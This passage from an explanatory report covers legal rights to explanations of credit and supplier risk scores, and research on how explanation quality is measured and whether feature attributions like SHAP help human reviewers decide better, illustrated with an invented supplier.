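SCHUFA welcomed the rulings, saying they confirmed its practice on central points, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). Martin Baumann, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, told Schaaf that requiring people to show a serious disadvantage first would gradually hollow out the right. The presumption addresses part of his complaint, because anyone with a refusal letter and a record of the score's transmission can rely on it. But it doesn't help people who want to check a score before they apply for anything, when correcting a mistake would help them most.

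### Statutes that go further

German law fills much of that gap from 20 November 2026. According to ZDFheute, credit agencies must then disclose, on request, every score they calculated for a person in the previous twelve months, the data they used, and the criteria that most influenced the score. Reuters notes that people have this new right even if they haven't been refused a loan or lease. Unlike the score tables of 2023 or a formula, this disclosure gives people both a rough equivalent of reason codes and the data to check whether the facts behind them are true.

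Two EU laws put duties on the organisation that uses the score. Under the revised consumer credit directive, consumers assessed by automated means can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view of it, and have the lender review the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives affected people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud.

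Both laws could cover information that a credit agency doesn't have. For example, a bank can explain how it combined SCHUFA's data with its own, but SCHUFA can explain only its part.

### Why most suppliers have none of these rights

The GDPR's full title refers to the protection of natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies. Velmar Fittings is a company, so it can't use the GDPR to demand an explanation of its risk score, however decisive the score was. A self-employed electrician who supplies the same buyer can, because data about the business is also data about the electrician. A company's owner can too if the score draws on the owner's own credit history, but only for that personal data.

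| Law | Who can use it | When | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, main rule | Consumers and firms with revenue up to $1 million | After a lender refuses credit | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to them |
| Regulation B, other business credit | Larger firms and applicants for trade credit | On written request after a refusal | A written statement of reasons |
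| GDPR | Natural persons | When a score is decisive for a serious decision | An understandable account of the logic, such as the effect of changed data |
| German law from 20 November 2026 | Natural persons | On request | Scores from the past twelve months, the data used and the most influential criteria |
| Colorado law from 1 January 2027 | Bank customers | After a bank refuses a loan or an account | The data used and a way to correct it |

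None of these laws helps a company that loses a supply contract because of its score. Such a company has to rely on rules for particular kinds of rating, such as those for SPRS and for ESG ratings in the EU, or on its contract with the buyer. A buyer that scores both companies and self-employed people would find it simplest to give all of them the explanation it owes the self-employed.

### What the reviewer needs is different

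The rights in the table belong to the person or firm being scored, and they usually apply after the decision, whereas the reviewer needs an explanation before it. The four people who wrote to SCHUFA in 2023 were still waiting for a final ruling more than three years later, which is too long for a reviewer who has to decide on a supplier within days.

The two explanations also differ in content. "Payment record" may be enough for an applicant, who knows which bills they have paid and can look for the mistake. A reviewer doesn't know this and needs the value, its source and its date. But a reviewer may also see information that the buyer has good reason to keep from the supplier, such as the name of an employee who reported fraud. A vendor's "legally compliant explanations" may therefore satisfy a duty to applicants but give a reviewer very little to check.

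Having to explain a refusal can improve the decision. The CFPB's 2022 circular cites American court rulings from 1983 and 2004 for the point that lenders who know they must give reasons are less likely to discriminate. Even where no law requires it, a buyer could ask reviewers to enter their principal reasons for rejecting a supplier and not accept "score above 0.40" as a reason.

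## How the quality of an explanation is measured

An explanation can meet a legal standard and still misdescribe the model or leave the reviewer no better informed. Researchers test explanations in many ways, with or without human participants, and the results often disagree. A vendor's claim that its explanations are "validated" therefore means little unless the buyer knows which test they passed.

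### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels. The lowest level, called functionally grounded, uses software to calculate a metric from the explanation and the model, without human participants. These metrics are inexpensive and can establish whether an explanation has a particular property, such as naming the inputs the model relied on, but not whether anybody understands it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters, or while a method is still too immature to test on people.

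At the middle level, ordinary people do a simplified task, as when Zhang's participants guessed strangers' incomes. Such experiments can show whether people are able to use a certain kind of explanation, but not whether it would help a buyer who knows the supplier and has ten minutes to decide. At the top level, experts do all or part of their real job, as the Dutch transport inspectors did in Bakker's study. These studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the explanation serves the buyer's purpose.

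For this top level, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing explanations against a demanding standard, how much explanations written by people help other people. A buyer could test a vendor's bar charts against both a bare score and notes from an experienced colleague.

### Removing inputs one at a time

Many computed metrics try to measure faithfulness. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a widely used pair of tests for image recognition. The deletion test removes inputs in the order in which the explanation ranks them, starting with the most important, and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should drop quickly. The insertion test starts with everything removed and puts the inputs back in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. The result is the area under the curve, which for *d* inputs is:

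area = (1/*d*) Σ ½ [*f*(*x*₍ₖ₋₁₎) + *f*(*x*₍ₖ₎)], for *k* = 1 to *d*

Here *f*(*x*₍ₖ₎) is the output with the top *k* inputs removed. A better explanation gives a smaller area in the deletion test and a larger area in the insertion test.

As with Shapley values, each removed input needs a substitute value. The invented supplier shows how much the choice matters. Its attributions ranked the inputs as payment, delivery, country when the comparison was a supplier with no problems, and as payment, country, delivery when it was the whole pool. The table tests both rankings, first with zeros as replacement values and then with values drawn at random from the pool, averaging the scores:

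| Replacement values | Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Payment, delivery, country | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.198 |
| Zeros | Payment, country, delivery | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.212 |
| From the pool | Payment, delivery, country | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.315 |
| From the pool | Payment, country, delivery | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.308 |

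The first ranking scores better when the test uses zeros as replacement values. The second scores better when the test draws them from the pool, because 90% of the pool delivers late and a random replacement for late delivery is usually late delivery again. The insertion test's results reverse in the same way. Each ranking scores better when the test uses the same replacement values as its attributions did, so the test partly measures whether those values match.

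The differences in this example are small, but the problem also affects large models. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking depended heavily on the replacement values. They also prove that this happens with models as simple as a weighted sum. Replacing inputs with zeros gives four methods the best possible deletion score, while adding random noise gives it to two different methods. A vendor could therefore choose the replacement that makes its own method score well.

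Replacement values can also create cases that don't exist. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that when an oval part of a photograph is put back onto a plain background, the model may classify it as a balloon. With suppliers, if late payment is recorded as 0 or 1, replacing it with the pool's average would produce a value such as 0.2, which no real company has. Picard and colleagues found that the replacements that removed the most information also produced the least realistic images. The insertion test gave steadier rankings than the deletion test, but 80% of its score came from images unlike those the model was trained on.

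Retraining the model after each removal avoids this problem because the new model is trained on data containing the replacement values. But the test then describes the new model rather than the one that scored the supplier. Katakam notes that the test also evaluates a ranking averaged over all cases, which gives little information about any single explanation.

The term "deletion test" covers different measurements. Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability of the predicted class, while Oliveira e Silva and colleagues track how uncertain the model becomes. A buyer who receives a deletion score should ask what the tester measured and what replaced the deleted values. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of explanation metrics, calls the choice of replacement an important parameter. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026)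 sets a good example by listing the replacement rule as part of its test and specifying three versions of it.

A simpler variant suits explanations that name a few reasons without ranking every input. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) describes two measures that DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020, which for a single case are:

comprehensiveness = *f*(all inputs) − *f*(all except the stated reasons)

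sufficiency = *f*(all inputs) − *f*(only the stated reasons)

A good explanation scores high on the first measure and low on the second. With zeros as replacements, "late delivery together with late payment" scores 0.55 on the first and 0.12 on the second for the invented supplier. "High-risk country" scores 0.12 and 0.55, so two runs of the model are enough to show that it is a poor reason.

### Stability and brevity

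If two suppliers are nearly identical, a reviewer would expect nearly identical explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure this by making a small change ε to the inputs and comparing the attributions φ before and after:

sensitivity = ‖φ(*x* + ε) − φ(*x*)‖ / (|*f*(*x* + ε) − *f*(*x*)| + δ)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values mean more stable explanations. Other versions divide by the size of the change in the inputs instead, which can give a very different result.

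For example, a supplier has all three marks, and its bills are on average 31 days overdue, one day past the buyer's cut-off for late payment. If that average drops by one day, the late payment mark disappears and the attributions for delivery, payment and country change from 1.4, 1.6 and 0.5 to 1.0, 0 and 0.5. This change of 1.65 looks large for a single day, but the log-odds also drop by 2.0, so the formula above gives a moderate 0.82. Both explanations are faithful, and the buyer's cut-off caused the jump. An explanation that always gave the country as the main reason would be perfectly stable but usually wrong.

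Sparsity measures whether an explanation concentrates on a few inputs, which researchers assume makes it easier to read. One version divides the sum of the attributions, ignoring their signs, by the square root of the sum of their squares:

sparsity = ‖φ‖₁ / ‖φ‖₂

The sparsity score is 1 if one input gets all the attribution and √3 (about 1.73) if three inputs share it equally. The invented supplier's attributions score 1.60 when it is compared with the supplier with no problems and 1.23 when it is compared with the pool. The pool version counts as better on this measure, although it gives almost no weight to late delivery, which the referral depended on. Attributing the result only to the country would score 1, the best possible value. Neither stability nor sparsity can show that an explanation is true.

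### Why the right answer is seldom available

The most direct test would compare an explanation with the correct one. Katakam does this on artificial data with three measures. Rank correlation compares the explanation's ordering of the inputs by importance with the correct ordering. Top-*k* precision is the share of the *k* truly most important inputs that the explanation also puts in its top *k*. Noise mass is the share of credit the explanation gives to irrelevant inputs.

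This is rarely possible with real data. A buyer's records may show that a supplier failed, but not which inputs the model relied on to score that supplier. A readable formula helps a great deal, but the right answer still depends on the comparison group, as the four sets of attributions for the invented supplier showed.

Asking experts which explanation looks right doesn't show which one matches what the model used. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the model recognised the car partly from the road, an explanation that highlights the road is correct, but a test based on where people see the car would give it a low score. A credit expert might likewise prefer "pays late" to "high-risk country" even if the model had used only the country. Katakam calls such tests circular, and says the same of tests that reward explanation methods for agreeing with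 each other.

Katakam scored explanations only for cases the model classified correctly, because a model may not follow the rule behind artificial data. This is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves out the model's mistakes, where a reviewer most needs an accurate explanation.

### Measures taken from people

In forward simulation, people see an explanation and then predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Mayne and colleagues used the same idea with language models in place of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a reverse version, in which people say what would have to change to get a different output.

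The forward test can be done on paper for the invented supplier. A reader who knows the referral threshold sees one explanation of this supplier's score and predicts whether the model would refer each of the other seven kinds of supplier. The reader treats the attributions as points and subtracts those for each missing mark. With attributions measured against the supplier with no problems, all seven predictions are correct. With attributions measured against the pool, five are correct, because late delivery looks unimportant. A reader who believes that the country decides referral gets only three right. The pool version therefore does worse on this test, although it did better on sparsity and in one of the deletion tests.

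A reviewer's job is not to predict the model, and someone could correctly predict that it would refer Velmar Fittings without noticing that the payment record belonged to another company. A second kind of test therefore measures whether people detect the model's errors. Its results need careful interpretation because people can catch more errors simply by rejecting more recommendations. Suppose 15 of 20 recommendations are right. A reviewer who accepts all 20 makes 15 correct decisions. A reviewer who rejects three of the five wrong recommendations and four of the right ones catches more errors but makes only 14 correct decisions.

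Decision accuracy counts both kinds of mistake, and researchers often record the time taken as well. Measuring accuracy requires known outcomes, which a buyer has only for suppliers it approved in the past. Ratings are much easier to collect, because researchers can ask people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying, or whether it increased their trust in the model, and have answers within minutes. But a rating measures how people feel about an explanation, and more trust is good only if the model is reliable.

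### How correct an explanation has to be

Developers try to raise faithfulness scores because they assume people will then understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 200 people recruited online. Each participant saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. There was no real AI, and the researchers generated the lines at random, then added a peak to every A line and a valley to every B line. The random waves were about as large as these additions, which made the peak or valley hard to see. Coloured shading that resembled a feature attribution showed which part of the line had determined the label.

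One group saw shading in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers moved it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region. Even correct shading only showed people where to look, so they had to work out for themselves that peaks meant A and valleys meant B. They had 20 practice lines, with the AI's label shown after each one, and then 20 test lines without answers. Guessing would get half of the test lines right.

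| Correctness of the shading | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when 70% or 55% of the shading was correct than when all of it was. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as the true difference could be anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about two. Baer and colleagues ruled out a further drop of ten points or more between 70% and 55%, and suggest a threshold between 70% and 100%. However, accuracy at 70% was already within five points of guessing, so it had little room to fall. The result therefore does not show that further errors are harmless once an explanation is 30% wrong.

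Fully correct shading helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw it, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none, though some of these 11 may have understood the rule without being able to state it. With 70% or 55% correct shading, nobody got more than 15 right. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the line underneath, so they may have misunderstood what the shading was for.

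People's ratings of their understanding were a poor guide to how well they did. With fully correct shading, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the shading was 70% or 55% correct, 40% and 37% still agreed, although most people in those groups were close to guessing. In the group with fully correct shading, ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 across the five questions, but the link appeared mainly among people who predicted well. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero. A satisfaction survey may therefore be least informative when the explanations are faulty, which is when a buyer most needs a warning.

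The experiment had no group without shading, so it can't show whether partly wrong explanations were useless or misleading. Its lines also had no meaning for the participants, whereas a supplier reviewer knows what late payment is. That knowledge could help the reviewer spot a bad explanation, or it could make a plausible but false one more convincing. The 85% figure doesn't apply directly to supplier scores either, because an explanation of a supplier's score usually goes wrong by naming the wrong input, not by highlighting slightly too far to one side.

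Other studies have compared computed metrics with people's ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found only weak links between the two, even when it combined several metrics. The metrics in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study did not predict how clear analysts found attributions or how confident they felt. These results are a good reason not to substitute metrics for testing with people. But Baer's experiment suggests that the ratings may be flawed too, so tests of what people can do with an explanation are a better standard for judging metrics than ratings are.

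### Trust in a carmaker's recommendations

Companies often have only computed metrics and ratings to judge explanations by. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes adding explanations to a BMW model for goodwill requests, which recommends what percentage of the cost BMW should pay for repairs that the warranty doesn't cover. Of about 689,000 requests in an earlier study, nearly half had needed a human assessor. The software calculates SHAP attributions for each recommendation and turns them into a short text listing the main points for and against the request.

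The explanations passed two technical tests. To test stability, Haas and colleagues made tiny changes to 100 requests, such as adding a month to the car's age. The recommendations almost never changed, and the two most important inputs stayed the same in at least 96% of cases. The five most important inputs changed in about half of cases. The researchers considered this stable enough, which is reasonable if assessors read only the first two reasons. To test faithfulness, they ran deletion tests on 578 requests. The model's error rose sharply when they removed the most important input, then kept rising as they removed more, until it levelled off.

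The sharp rise after the first removal is encouraging, but the deletion test was fairly easy. It replaced missing inputs with random values from the data, much as SHAP does in its calculation, and the supplier example shows how this can favour a method. The researchers also reported no comparison with another ranking or a random order, although removing inputs in almost any order would probably increase the error. They saw no need to test whether the attributions add up correctly, since Shapley values always do. However, all four sets of attributions for the invented supplier also add up correctly, and they disagree about how much late delivery matters.

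Haas and colleagues then surveyed 23 people who used, built or supervised the system. The typical participant agreed that the explanation increased their trust, that they would follow the recommendation because of it, and that it would help them finish faster. In an earlier survey of 36 people, the typical respondent had said that every type of explanation was useful, and the researchers suspect that many had not understood the differences. They also think that involving staff in the design improved attitudes to the system, so the explanations may not fully account for the positive responses. BMW funded the study and employed two of the five authors, though the researchers state that the company had no part in the study's design or analysis.

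None of this shows that assessors made better decisions. The study did not time them, give them wrong recommendations to catch, or compare them with assessors who saw only the recommended percentage. People who are willing to follow a recommendation because of its explanation may have found good reasons in the explanation, or they may have stopped checking. Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust may lead to overreliance, and suggest monitoring for it.

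Speed would be easy to measure. Accuracy is harder, because no goodwill payment is objectively correct and the model learned to imitate past assessors. BMW could still enter a false mileage in some old requests and count how many assessors notice it with and without the explanation. If those who saw the explanation trusted the system more but caught no more false entries, the survey's positive results would be a reason for concern.

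## What reviewers do with scores and explanations

To test whether explanations improve decisions, an experiment must compare reviewers who see a score with an explanation to reviewers who see only the score. Comparing the first group with reviewers who see neither can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score. Suppose a model judges 80% of suppliers correctly and reviewers working alone judge 65% correctly. Even a meaningless chart would raise the reviewers' accuracy by 15 percentage points if it persuaded them to accept every recommendation.

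Some encouraging results have this flaw. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues (2018) in which five anaesthetists saw a model's predictions together with SHAP explanations. They got better at spotting patients whose blood oxygen was about to drop during surgery, but nobody saw the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

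### Adding attributions to a confidence score

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) compared people's judgements of a model's predictions with and without a SHAP chart. They asked 102 undergraduates on a machine learning course to decide whether a model was right to predict that each of ten people from census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The students first saw five facts about the person, the model's confidence in that prediction and its average confidence. After answering, they saw the same case with a SHAP chart and could change their answer.

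The students were right 59% of the time before seeing the charts and 61% afterwards. A further test showed that any true difference was very probably smaller than five points, which is evidence that the charts made little difference rather than just a failure to detect one. The charts didn't make the task feel easier either. On a separate set of cases, students rated their effort at 4.8 out of 9 with the charts and 4.7 without them.

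Afterwards the students discussed the cases in groups and wrote 22 reports on how they had decided. They relied most on the facts about the person, then on the model's confidence. If a SHAP chart made sense to them, they took it as a sign that the prediction was right. If it looked odd, they adjusted the confidence in their heads. One group thought the model should have been more confident, because a capital gain had lowered the probability of a high income. Weerts and colleagues worry about the reliance on confidence, since confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. However, the students wrote the reports in hindsight and may have misremembered what swayed them.

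In another experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about Portuguese pupils' maths results. There were 13 facts about each pupil, so a chart had more chance to be useful. Again, having a chart made no significant difference, and charts that matched people's intuitions helped no more than those that didn't. This result is much less precise, as the odds of a correct answer with a chart could have been anywhere from half to about two and a half times the odds without one.

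The charts did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 2 of 20 written answers mentioned absences without a chart, compared with 11 of 29 when a chart gave absences a large contribution. So an attribution can draw attention to a fact that people would otherwise overlook. In the student cases, people could learn nothing more about the fact once they had noticed it. A supplier reviewer who notices "late payment" can open the credit file and find another company's number on it.

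### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

Professionals doing their own work might get more out of explanations than students do. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three fraud analysts on real orders from an online retailer. The retailer's model approves or declines the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to analysts, much as the buyer's model refers suppliers. The analysts worked first with the order data alone, then with the score added, and finally with explanations from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method. Half the orders were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

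The analysts were most accurate with the data alone, when they were right 62% of the time. They were right 51% of the time with the model's score and between 57% and 60% with explanations. With the score, they took about 15 seconds less per order than with the data alone. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score may have hurt accuracy because it gives little information about cases close to the threshold.

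It is less clear whether the explanations helped. None of the three methods was significantly better than the score alone. Together they reached 58%, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 16. The analysts also saw the explanations last, when they had had the most practice. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this experiment as showing a significant gain from explanations, which is a stronger claim than its results support.

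Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new orders, but made the task more like the analysts' job. About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in reality, and analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 orders. Two placebo conditions "explained" the score, one with randomly chosen inputs and the other with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

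They also measured mistakes in money. For a legitimate order worth *v*, they valued a correct approval at 4*v*, because the customer may come back. They put the expected cost of declining that order at 0.8*v*, since some customers pay another way and most return. Approving a fraudulent order costs 3*v*, which includes the lost goods, bank charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The measure is:

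share of revenue lost = Σ cost of each mistake / Σ 4*v* over all legitimate orders

This changes what counts as good work. If every order had the same value, an analyst who approved all of them would be right 85% of the time and lose about 13% of the possible revenue. No group of orders in the experiment reached 85% accuracy, yet the analysts lost less money in every one:

| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2024: accuracy | 2024: revenue lost | 2024: seconds |
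|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and random reasons | – | – | 83% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant reasons | – | – | 81% | 9.7% | 62 |

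This time the score raised accuracy, but mainly because analysts who saw it approved more orders, most of which were legitimate. They caught about half of the fraud with or without it, so the retailer saved no significant amount of money. The score did save 28 seconds per order, about 22 of them because analysts passed fewer orders to a senior colleague (2.2% with the score, compared with 5.9% without it). Amarasinghe and colleagues count each order passed on as ten extra minutes.

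Explanations brought no measurable benefit beyond the score. No method significantly changed the analysts' accuracy or the revenue lost, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them by about 15 seconds per order. Placebo explanations, which gave random or irrelevant reasons, did about as well as real ones. With real explanations, the analysts said "I'm sure" at least ten percentage points more often than with the score alone. They felt less sure with the placebos, so they were at least somewhat critical of the reasons they were given.

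The design limits these conclusions in two ways. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the study could detect only a large effect on fraud detection. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score and between 38% and 41% with real explanations, a drop that could be due to chance but would matter if it were real. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

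In interviews, the analysts asked how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions, rather than for a list of inputs. They also wanted the software to use the explanations to bring the relevant information to the front of the screen. This would be close to a data-linked reason, since analysts could get from the reason to the record more quickly.

### Eight versions of SHAP and 37 reviewers

The choice of method might explain the poor results, since Shapley values come in several versions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this in 3,735 reviews by 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. Two thirds of the participants already knew Shapley explanations. The cases came from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health, and from two kinds of model. For each case, people saw a score and could look through the data. Most also saw a bar chart of the four largest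 attributions and short reason codes such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing.

The versions differed in which values stood in for unknown inputs. In the table, the figures for accuracy and confidence are odds compared with seeing no explanation, so 1 means no change. The figures for clarity compare each version with the average explanation:

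| Stand-in values | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Taken together from past cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Drawn separately from past cases | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From past cases similar on the known inputs | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
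| From altered copies with a different result | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From past cases with a chosen result | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but the study could have missed a modest gain or loss. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, the result for averages would be consistent with accuracy anywhere from about 62% to 78% with one. A buyer can conclude that no version produced a dependable gain.

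Confidence rose clearly under three of the eight versions, with the odds of a higher rating increasing by 49%, 55% and 58%. A 55% increase in the odds is substantial, enough to move someone from a 50% chance of giving a higher rating to 61%. The 30% increase under a fourth version is borderline, and chance could explain the increases under the other four. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is therefore stronger than the table supports.

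Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The figures are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they don't show how often people accepted wrong scores with and without explanations. One step up the study's scale of model error cut the odds of a correct decision by 81%, so much depended on the score itself. The professional analysts were about 12% faster than the other participants on typical cases but no more accurate.

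People found the explanations clearest when the stand-in values came separately from past cases. For the invented supplier, that is the comparison with the whole pool, which almost hid the importance of late delivery. They found the comparison with zeros the most confusing, although for this supplier it was the best guide to what the model would do. The clearest explanation may therefore not be the most useful one. Computed metrics don't help in choosing between the two, since they predicted neither clarity nor confidence in this study. People were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few inputs, although such explanations score better on the sparsity metric.

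### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations can reduce overreliance under the right conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them reachable, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. For half of the 340 participants, it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

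The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort the route saves. It saves little in a small maze, which is easy to solve without help, but in a large one, following a line is much quicker and easier than solving the maze.

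If that is right, the same information should help less when it is harder to use. For another group, the researchers replaced the highlighted route with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These people accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the route, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. To make the route easier to use, the researchers coloured it blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though the group was too small to show that the problem would disappear in general. In a further experiment with 114 people, a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze reduced overreliance compared with a bonus of one cent.

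The same reasoning applies to the credit file of Velmar Fittings. Suppose that one referral in 100 is based on another company's record, and that wrongly rejecting a good supplier costs the buyer $3,000. Checking the record is worth $30 on average. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a 45-minute search through the agency's files costs $45 and isn't worth it, but a one-minute check through a link costs only $1. The counterpart of the blue line would be software that shows the company numbers from the credit file and the contract side by side and marks the difference.

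However, the $30 goes to the buyer, not to the reviewer who does the work. Reviewers may see even a one-minute check as a waste of time if the buyer judges them by how many cases they close. The bonus experiment suggests that what reviewers gain from being right affects how carefully they check.

### Making people think first

Software can also make reviewers form their own view before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) calls such measures cognitive forcing functions and reports a test with 199 people. From photographs of meals, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the estimated effect on carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the cases, it overlooked the main ingredient and so gave bad advice.

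Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the advice was wrong, people who saw it at once agreed with the AI's choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% of those who had to think first. But thinking first only partly undid the harm:

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Thinking first |
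|---|---|---|---|
| When the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| In all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Thinking first raised accuracy by 19 points on the cases with bad advice but by only one point overall, so people who thought first must have done worse when the advice was good, getting roughly 67% right instead of 72%. For the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, thinking first did not significantly reduce how often people followed wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that participants in this experiment did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

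A buyer might still want this trade if approving a supplier that then fails costs far more than a needless review. Catching more of the suppliers that the model wrongly rates as safe could then be worth losing some of its good advice. For suppliers above the referral threshold, the mistake to catch is usually a false alarm, so the trade may not be equally worthwhile. Unlike people judging photographs of meals, buyers also have relationships with the suppliers they assess. A buyer who has to record a view first may favour a familiar company out of loyalty and then defend that view.

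### Whether a reason can be verified

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) account for these mixed results by arguing that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation. A maze is the ideal case because the route is hard to find but easy to check. An attribution describes how the model reached its answer, which usually gives a person no way to check whether the answer is right.

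They support this with 29 published results. Their standard is complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in only five of the 29, such as the maze experiments and quiz questions where the explanation supplied the evidence for an answer. The team beat both the person and the AI in all five, but not in 21 of the others. It also beat both in the remaining three, but people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence achieved the same, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

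The pattern is striking, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and their count gives small and large studies equal weight. The tasks also differ in many ways besides verification, so something else about quizzes and mazes might account for the successes. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed the explanation and kept the mazes the same. They also show that being able to check an explanation is not enough, since written directions through a maze are as verifiable as a highlighted route but take more work and didn't help.

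Outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is also a demanding standard. If showing a reason helped reviewers catch a few more errors than showing only the score, it would be worth having even if the model alone were still more accurate, because many buyers need a person to make the decision anyway.

Fok and Weld's claim that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decisions doesn't carry over to suppliers. They argue that people need to check the answer, not the model's reasoning. That is true in a maze, where a valid route proves the answer however the AI found it. But a supplier reviewer can't check now whether a company will fail next year. The reviewer can check the facts behind the score, but there may be 30 of them. Only a faithful explanation leads the reviewer to the ones that matter, which the false "high-risk country" reason would not do.

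Even with a faithful reason and a perfect link, a reviewer can verify only the input. The reviewer can catch a wrong record like Velmar's, but confirming that a record is correct doesn't show whether the supplier will fail.

### What the reviewer can add

An attribution comes from the model and the data the model already has, so it can't supply a missing fact about the supplier. For example, the buyer's 50 past suppliers at 0.62 all had the same inputs, so they would all have received the same bar chart. Of those suppliers, 26 failed and 24 did not, and a reviewer could not have used the chart to tell the two groups apart.

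Knowing which records were missing would help, since only one of the ten suppliers with empty fields failed. A reviewer who rejected all 50 suppliers would have been right about 26 of them (52%), but approving those ten and rejecting the rest would have raised that to 34 (68%). In most of the experiments, participants had no such advantage because they saw much the same facts as the model. When Zhang and colleagues gave some participants an extra fact, it was too weak to matter.

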